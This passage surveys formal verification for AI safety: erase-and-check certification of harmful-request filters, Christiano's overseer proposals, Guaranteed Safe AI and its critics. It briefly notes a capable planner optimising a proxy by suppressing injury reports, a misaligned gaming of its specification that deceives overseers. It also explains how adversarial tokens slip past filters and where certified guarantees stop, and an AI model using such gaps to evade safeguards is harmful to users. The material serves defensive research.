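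Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, certifies a filter that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot. Some attacks add meaningless tokens to a harmful request so that the filter no longer flags it. Erase-and-check removes up to $d$ tokens in every permitted way, runs the filter on each result, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of these results is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the altered request whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The proof doesn't require analysing the filter's weights, so it works for a filter of any size.

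The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they can appear only at the end, covering up to $d$ added tokens takes $d + 1$ runs. If they can appear anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, covering up to three takes 166,751 runs and covering up to five takes about 79 million. False alarms also become more likely, because a harmless request can contain a fragment that looks harmful. For example, erasing the last two words of "how do I kill a frozen program" leaves "how do I kill a".

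The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests, or harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form. It also applies only to the request, not to the chatbot's answer. The filter learned what counts as "harmful" from its training examples, so the proof extends the filter's classifications to longer texts without showing that they are correct.

### Christiano's substitutes for a specification

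In 2018, Christiano suggested three ways around the lack of a specification when verifying powerful systems, a problem he thought looked fatal at first. All three use an overseer, meaning a person or system that can recognise a catastrophic output.

The first approach is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model can be much slower than the system it checks, because it doesn't have to run in deployment. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to the faster system. However, any mistake in the model of the overseer becomes a mistake in the specification.

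Christiano's second idea addresses this with amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from many copies of an AI assistant. If developers have a trusted model of the person and a verified assistant, they can combine the two into a trusted model of a more capable overseer, use that model to verify a better assistant, and repeat. The process still needs a trusted starting point. Christiano hoped the first assistant could be weak, or handle only a narrow range of questions, so that a worst-case guarantee would be easier to get.

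The last proposal does not use an explicit specification. A relaxation can be seen as giving an imaginary adversary more freedom than a real one has. In the semidefinite relaxation, for example, the adversary could use a mixture of two points outside the permitted square. Christiano suggested extending the overseer's judgment to these artificial cases, then showing that even this stronger adversary cannot cause anything the overseer would call a catastrophe. The result would have a statistical meaning that he described as subtle, and would not be a proof in the usual sense. It is unclear how anyone would judge a mixture of inputs that could never occur.

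Shah objected that verification methods usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, while consulting a model of an overseer takes a lot of computation. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more consultations than training does. Christiano answered that it might not if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes most of the network's capacity. Shah agreed that the number of consultations was not a clear obstacle in every case. Christiano did not consider any of the three proposals satisfactory on its own.

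### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the missing knowledge into a separate world model, which describes what follows from the AI system's outputs. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks possible versions of each of these three components by how much safety they would provide.

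| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language that another AI system interprets | A formal statement of a broad safety property |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and their circumstances. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful replaces this difficulty with another, because someone must then read its beliefs reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

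A measurable substitute for the property that matters may work until a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the specification limits the number of reported injuries, for instance, preventing reports may be easier for a powerful planner than preventing injuries.

Their main response is to specify less. A self-driving car can have a formal rule against collisions even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to its camera. They also propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject a login without the right credentials.

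For human behaviour, they suggest that the world model should list a set of possible reactions instead of predicting one, and that the verifier should check them all. They would also include the chance that the world model is wrong. If it fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof of safety over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. A guarantee for a long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate world model, or it has to cover short periods and be renewed.

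### The argument over world models

In the best-known critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved only that the code would run as designed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes a fifth of that risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

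Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people, he says, would take a simulation of the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state would be just as hard. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need over a billion terabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He favours building formally verified tools but does not think they can replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

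Supporters answer that the proposal does not need an exact simulation or a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe notes in a comment on Dickson's essay that the specification may permit a stated probability of harm. Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks a guarantee for arbitrary DNA, while the original proposal was to block certain pathogens. The correction is fair, but it narrows the guarantee, because screening for a list of known pathogens won't stop a new one.

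*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives a fuller defence, arguing that a world model has to be sound but can be imprecise. If a sound model places a temperature below 50 degrees, a proof that relies only on that limit holds whatever the exact temperature is. The co-author gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This crude model was good enough for the robot to beat most human opponents. But the co-author concedes that the model had no certified limit on its error, so it is an example of a useful world model, not a sound one.

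The same defence relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the world model, the system switches to a simpler and safer backup controller. The verifier has to show only that the main controller never leaves the region from which the backup can recover, which may require looking just two steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The monitor does, however, have to detect an error while the backup can still recover.

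Another commenter raises the harder question of how to build a sound model of human psychology. A model that allows every possible reaction to a message is sound, but some of those reactions are harmful, so the verifier would reject every message. For the verifier to approve anything, the model has to exclude some reactions, and someone has to establish that people never react in those ways. A loose convex relaxation has a similar problem, except that it encloses a network whose weights are all known. Hatfield-Dodds considers it absurd to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI systems to argue that it is necessary.

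Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Supporters of the programme replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, would test it. The control benchmarks from the 2026 contest already combine a model of motion, a safety property and a verifier, but they come from a separate line of research and have only a few state variables.

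The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to make little difference until it is too late, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to write proofs, suggest specifications and find cases where two specifications differ. Vibecheck, the contest's AI-written runner-up, is some evidence for the optimists, but only about building the verifier. If an AI system proposes a definition of harm, or a model of how people react to advice, someone still has to judge whether the proposal is right.
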